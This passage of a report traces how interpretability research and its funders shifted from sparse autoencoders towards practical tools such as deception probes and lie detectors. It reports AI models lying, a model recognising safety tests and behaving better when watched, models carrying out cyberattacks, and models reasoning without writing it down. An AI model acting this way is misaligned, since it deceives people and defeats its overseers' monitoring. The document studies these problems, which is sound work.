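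Lie detectors did worse in later tests. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, in seven datasets that varied the reason for lying and what the lie was about. Existing detectors, both black-box and white-box, consistently missed some types of lie. They did especially badly when the text alone didn't reveal whether the model had lied. White-box methods would be most valuable in those cases, because a monitor that reads only the conversation can't identify the lie.

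So the pilot is a reasonable bet on an unfinished method. Its requirement that probes outperform black-box baselines also seems well chosen, since a probe can seem excellent when tested on lies that any careful reader would spot.

The Apollo paper shows that a funder's stated purpose can reveal little about the research that follows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Apollo general support without mentioning probes, and Apollo produced one of the better-known papers on them. The AI Safety Fund later paid Apollo specifically for a black-box monitor. Bilal Chughtai, who co-wrote the paper, had also received a stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund. None of this proves that any particular grant paid for the probes, but general support and stipends left people free to switch to working on them.

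### Google DeepMind loses patience with sparse autoencoders

Chughtai later joined Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported that SAEs had done badly at the practical task of detecting users with harmful intentions, including users who disguised their requests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). If SAE features matched real concepts inside the model, a detector built from a few of them should not depend on superficial details and should work well on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

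The team trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on the new examples. A detector that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar examples but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

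The researchers partly explained the failure by training a linear probe on activity that an SAE had rebuilt, instead of on the original activity. This probe also did worse on the new examples, apparently because the rebuilt activity lacked information that the probe needed.

SAEs did help the team notice that harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as how often they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which may have made the ordinary probes look better. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 23 February 2025) found that simpler methods could uncover this sort of problem about as well. The paper also compared SAEs with simple baselines on several probing tasks and found no clear advantage.

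Max Tegmark co-wrote that study, and Tallinn had supported his group at MIT. Tallinn's gift may or may not have helped pay for the work. Either way, a group backed by a smaller funder helped change researchers' minds about the field's most popular method.

Smith and colleagues thought the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they didn't call them useless. They advised researchers still working on SAEs to spend less effort on getting better reconstructions from fewer features, and instead to pick a known flaw and show that they had fixed it. Open Philanthropy had asked applicants for almost the same thing a few weeks earlier.

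### From full explanation to practical use

DeepMind's team announced a broader change on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, including Chughtai. The team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks, and would now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress with "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on today's models. They recommended starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probes, and inventing new ones only if those failed.

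*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes its main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in certain safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to reduce this awareness, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The steering direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't beat it despite years of work on them. The paper presents this as evidence that interpretability researchers can be useful while understanding very little of what a model does.

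The team rejected the description of this change as a move from basic to applied research. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that researchers could still follow their curiosity, but that after about two weeks they should look for an objective task that could show whether they had found something true and useful. He still considered SAEs good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. They performed worse than simpler methods mainly when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to find. FAR.AI, which Coefficient largely funds, helped to spread the idea by publishing the talk.

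A drawback of the new approach is that some discoveries take longer than two weeks to prove useful for any task, and a theory such as the one behind Timaeus might look like a failure for years before it succeeded. DeepMind's researchers accepted that ambitious work might succeed with more time and money, but argued that one more researcher would probably do more good elsewhere.

Anthropic made its own change public a year later, on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the company's team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it would continue some basic science.

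Anthropic put more weight on new needs than on the disappointing progress DeepMind had stressed. Its models had begun to misbehave in ways that required investigation, including cyberattacks on real systems, and people wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Written reasoning was also becoming less informative. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.

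Schmidt Sciences has funded five projects on the faithfulness of written reasoning. That work will be less valuable if models do more of their thinking without writing it down, while the research on probes that Schmidt funded later will be more valuable. Coefficient's grant to Sarah Wiegreffe looks well timed, because she is testing how much dangerous work a model can do without writing anything down.

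Work in the older part of the field has continued despite the turn. In November 2026, 27 researchers, mostly from universities, published a survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that pragmatic interpretability occupied the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time researchers, so the whole field can appear to change direction when a few dozen people change their minds.

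### Did the funders lead, follow or read the same papers?

Putting the calls and the research in order gives a partial answer.

| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI with Eric Schmidt | Call for research that includes an "AI lie detector" |
| 6 February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Call that favours practical uses of white-box methods |
| February 2025 | Apollo Research; Kantamneni and colleagues | Good results for deception probes; poor ones for SAEs |
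| March 2025 | Google DeepMind | SAEs lose to probes, and the team gives them lower priority |
| 1 December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Public move away from full explanation |
| March 2026 | Schmidt Sciences | Pilot on detecting and reducing deception |
| From June 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Up to $160 million for Resolution, which absorbs Timaeus |
| 3 December 2026 | Anthropic | Public move towards near-term safety uses |

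Open Philanthropy's call came about seven weeks before DeepMind's results on SAEs and almost ten months before DeepMind changed its approach, so it can't have been a response to either. But other teams' disappointing results on unlearning and steering, which Smith and colleagues cite, had already appeared in October 2024 and January 2025. Open Philanthropy's staff also cited a disappointing steering experiment. They recognised the problem early, but specialists who followed the literature could have reached the same view.

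Open Philanthropy is also unlikely to have caused the change in direction at the companies. Google pays DeepMind's researchers, who spent a year on SAEs and gave their own results as a reason for stopping. Anthropic's team doesn't need grants either. If researchers who don't need philanthropic money went in the same direction as those who depend on it, funders' preferences can't fully explain the change.

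The influences on the Schmidt Sciences pilot are harder to identify. The pilot opened more than a year after Open Philanthropy's call and nearly four months after DeepMind's announcement, and its terms fit both. The foundation could have taken its rules on baselines and SAEs from Open Philanthropy, from DeepMind or from the papers that influenced them, and the dates don't show which. The pilot's subject does predate those rules, since a programme that Eric Schmidt helped to fund was already seeking a lie detector in 2023, when hopes for SAEs were still rising.

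Funders' decisions did not always follow from research results. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for mechanistic interpretability because the subject had become popular, well before the disappointing results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The AI Safety Fund left interpretability out of its 2024 calls when enthusiasm was high, so disappointment can't have been the reason.

Other funders put more money into basic research after DeepMind's announcement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund greatly increased its support for Simplex in 2026, though much of that money came from Moskovitz. Schmidt Sciences included basic questions in its Trustworthy AI call. Coefficient made its largest technical safety grant to Resolution, which grew partly out of Timaeus, whose theory is among the longest-term work in interpretability. Resolution will also do other alignment research, so the grant is only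 partly a bet on that theory, but it suggests that Coefficient is still willing to fund ambitious ideas.

The companies' change in priorities also affects what outside money can add. Anthropic's researchers can build white-box monitors for models whose weights no university has, and can test them on real misbehaviour. An academic with a grant from the Schmidt Sciences pilot will usually have to work on an open-weight model and hope that the results carry over. But both companies now give lower priority to the slower research into how networks come to work as they do, and the smaller models that academics can afford are often good enough for that research.
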